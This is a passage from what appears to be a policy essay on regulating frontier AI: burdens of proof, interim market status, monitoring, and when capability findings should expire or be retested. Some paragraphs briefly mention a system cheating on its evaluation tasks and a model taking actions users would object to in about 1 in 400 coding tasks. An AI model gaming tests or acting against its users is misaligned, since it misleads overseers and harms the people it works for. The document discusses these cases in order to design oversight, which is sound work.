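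The drafter also needs to say which burden the presumption shifts. In US federal civil cases, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the burden of production, though a statute can provide otherwise. Anthropic could then defeat the presumption by producing some contrary evidence, and the regulator would still have to persuade the official. The EU's presumption for models with large training runs goes further, because the provider loses if its arguments are insufficient.

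If a system spoils its third-stage results by cheating, the agency could repair the affected tasks and retest the system once. If the retest is also spoiled, the official would decide from the other evidence, so that repeated cheating could not delay classification indefinitely.

### The status of a system while the case is open

Even a 90-day procedure leaves open whether the system may be on the market in the meantime, and this can matter more than the formal burden of proof. If the system stays on sale throughout a year-long case, the developer gets most of the benefit of winning and has little reason to hurry, whereas the agency has little reason to hurry if the system stays off the market.

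Interim restriction is the safer choice for releases that nobody can undo. Its main failure is a backlog of harmless systems waiting for an official to become available. The agency can detect this by publishing how long it holds each system and how many it clears. If it clears nine out of ten after holding them for four months, it is delaying many useful products to catch a few. A maximum holding period would limit these delays, as long as it did not end in automatic clearance.

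Interim permission with monitoring avoids that delay, provided the developer can still withdraw the system. Monitoring can fail because the harm comes too quickly or is too rare to appear in the records. According to Transformer, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 tasks. A sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about 25 such cases, but probably no examples of an event that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Signs of failure include late incident reports, repeated requests for more time and systems that the agency finds are above the line after months on sale. Developers should have to report customers' long tasks as well as incidents, since a growing number of successes on long tasks would be evidence about the system's time horizon.

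A deadline for more testing helps only if the tests can answer the question in time. Another 60 days with METR's January suite would not have settled the status of Opus 4.6 at a 95% standard, because the suite had far too few long tasks. In a case like this, the agency could keep granting extensions while the interval stayed the same width. Before ordering more tests, it should calculate how much they are likely to narrow the interval. It should also specify what happens if the question is still undecided at the deadline, preferably a ruling against the party that could have supplied the missing evidence.

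An intermediate tier would let the developer release the system under limits, such as hosted access only, checks on customers or a cap on how long the system can run without human approval. This can reduce both kinds of error while the case is open. But the temporary status may suit everyone so well that nobody finishes the case, and the tier would then fill up with old systems that rarely leave it. A cap on running time could also miss the danger, because an AI agent often quickly finishes a task that takes people a long time. The statute should give the tier its own evidence test, as it would for any other consequence, and end each placement after a fixed time unless the agency renews it and gives reasons.

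These options can be combined. A developer might offer a system through its own servers under monitoring while the agency holds back publication of the weights. The statute should specify which status applies from the first day, because an argument over interim status could otherwise take as long as the classification.

### Why findings go out of date

A correct classification can later become wrong because developers keep training their models, customers build better scaffolds, and laboratories replace their task suites.

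Anthropic's threshold shows how quickly a finding can become doubtful. In August 2026, the company publicly concluded that its research acceleration had not reached a factor of 2. By early November, Cotra reports, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she thought it already had. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold. The August conclusion may therefore have gone out of date within three months or been wrong from the start. Every finding should record the version, scaffold, suite and date of the test, so that reviewers can tell an outdated finding from one that was always wrong.

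Court cases move much more slowly than AI advances. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizons of leading systems grow about 75% even during the 90-day procedure. In the titanium dioxide dispute, about three years passed between the first judgment and the decision on appeal. Time horizons would double nine or ten times in that period.

The disputed model does not improve at that rate if its developer leaves it unchanged, but a judgment about it may have little bearing on the products on sale by then. If the agency had to wait for that judgment before testing a successor, the developer could keep each new version on the market by appealing the classification of the previous one. The statute should let the agency classify new versions during an appeal and apply the existing classification to minor updates in the meantime.

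### Fixed expiry or retesting on defined changes

A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce. It also catches changes that nobody reported, such as better tools from other companies. The right period depends on how far the system was below the line. If a clearance also covers the developer's later versions, and they might improve as fast as leading models, a cautious period is

T = D × log₂(L / u)

where D is the doubling time, L is the line and u is the upper bound of the system's measured time horizon. With a doubling time of 110 days and an 8-hour line, a clearance would last 330 days for an upper bound of 1 hour, 110 days for 4 hours and 46 days for 6 hours. This is probably too cautious for a clearance that covers a single unchanged version, because the trend includes improvements from training new models.

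Fixed expiry leads to unnecessary testing. METR lists nine model evaluation reports in 2025, some covering more than one model. If 30 systems needed a new test every four months, an agency would have to complete 90 tests a year. An overloaded agency might renew findings without looking at them. Nearly identical renewals with no new evidence would be a sign of this.

Retesting on defined changes puts the effort where the facts are likely to have changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early version of this idea. Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. A statute could similarly let a clearance cover later versions until one of these events occurs:

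| Change | Evidence that should trigger a new test |
|---|---|
| Further training | A higher score on the 20 screening tasks than the last fully tested version, by a margin set in advance |
| New scaffold or tools | The same increase in the screening score, whoever built the tools |
| More computation during use | A limit above the one in the official test |
| New suite or corrected method | A recalculated probability on the other side of the cutoff |
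| Customer experience | Repeated, documented successes on tasks longer than the line |

Developers could evade such triggers by dividing a large improvement into many small updates, each too minor to require a test. The agency should compare every update with the last fully tested version, not with the previous update. A long run of updates just below the trigger would suggest this kind of evasion. Outside tools are harder to cover because the developer may not know about them, so the agency would need to repeat the screening test with popular scaffolds from time to time.

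Using both methods would cover more cases than either alone. A defined change would prompt an early retest, and the finding would expire on a fixed date if no such change had been reported. The fixed period could then be longer than the formula suggests, especially for systems that rarely change.

The statute must also specify what happens if a finding expires before the new test is ready. The developer bears the risk of delay if an expired clearance forces the system off the market, while the public bears it if the clearance stays valid until the agency acts. With an expired restriction, the public bears the risk if the restriction lapses, and the developer bears it if the restriction stays in force. A system's capability is unlikely to fall merely because time passes, but better tests may show that the original restriction was wrong. A developer should therefore be able to request a new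 test before the expiry date whenever it has a correction or substantial new data. If it makes that request in time and the agency misses its deadline, an interim status should replace the old finding until the test is complete.
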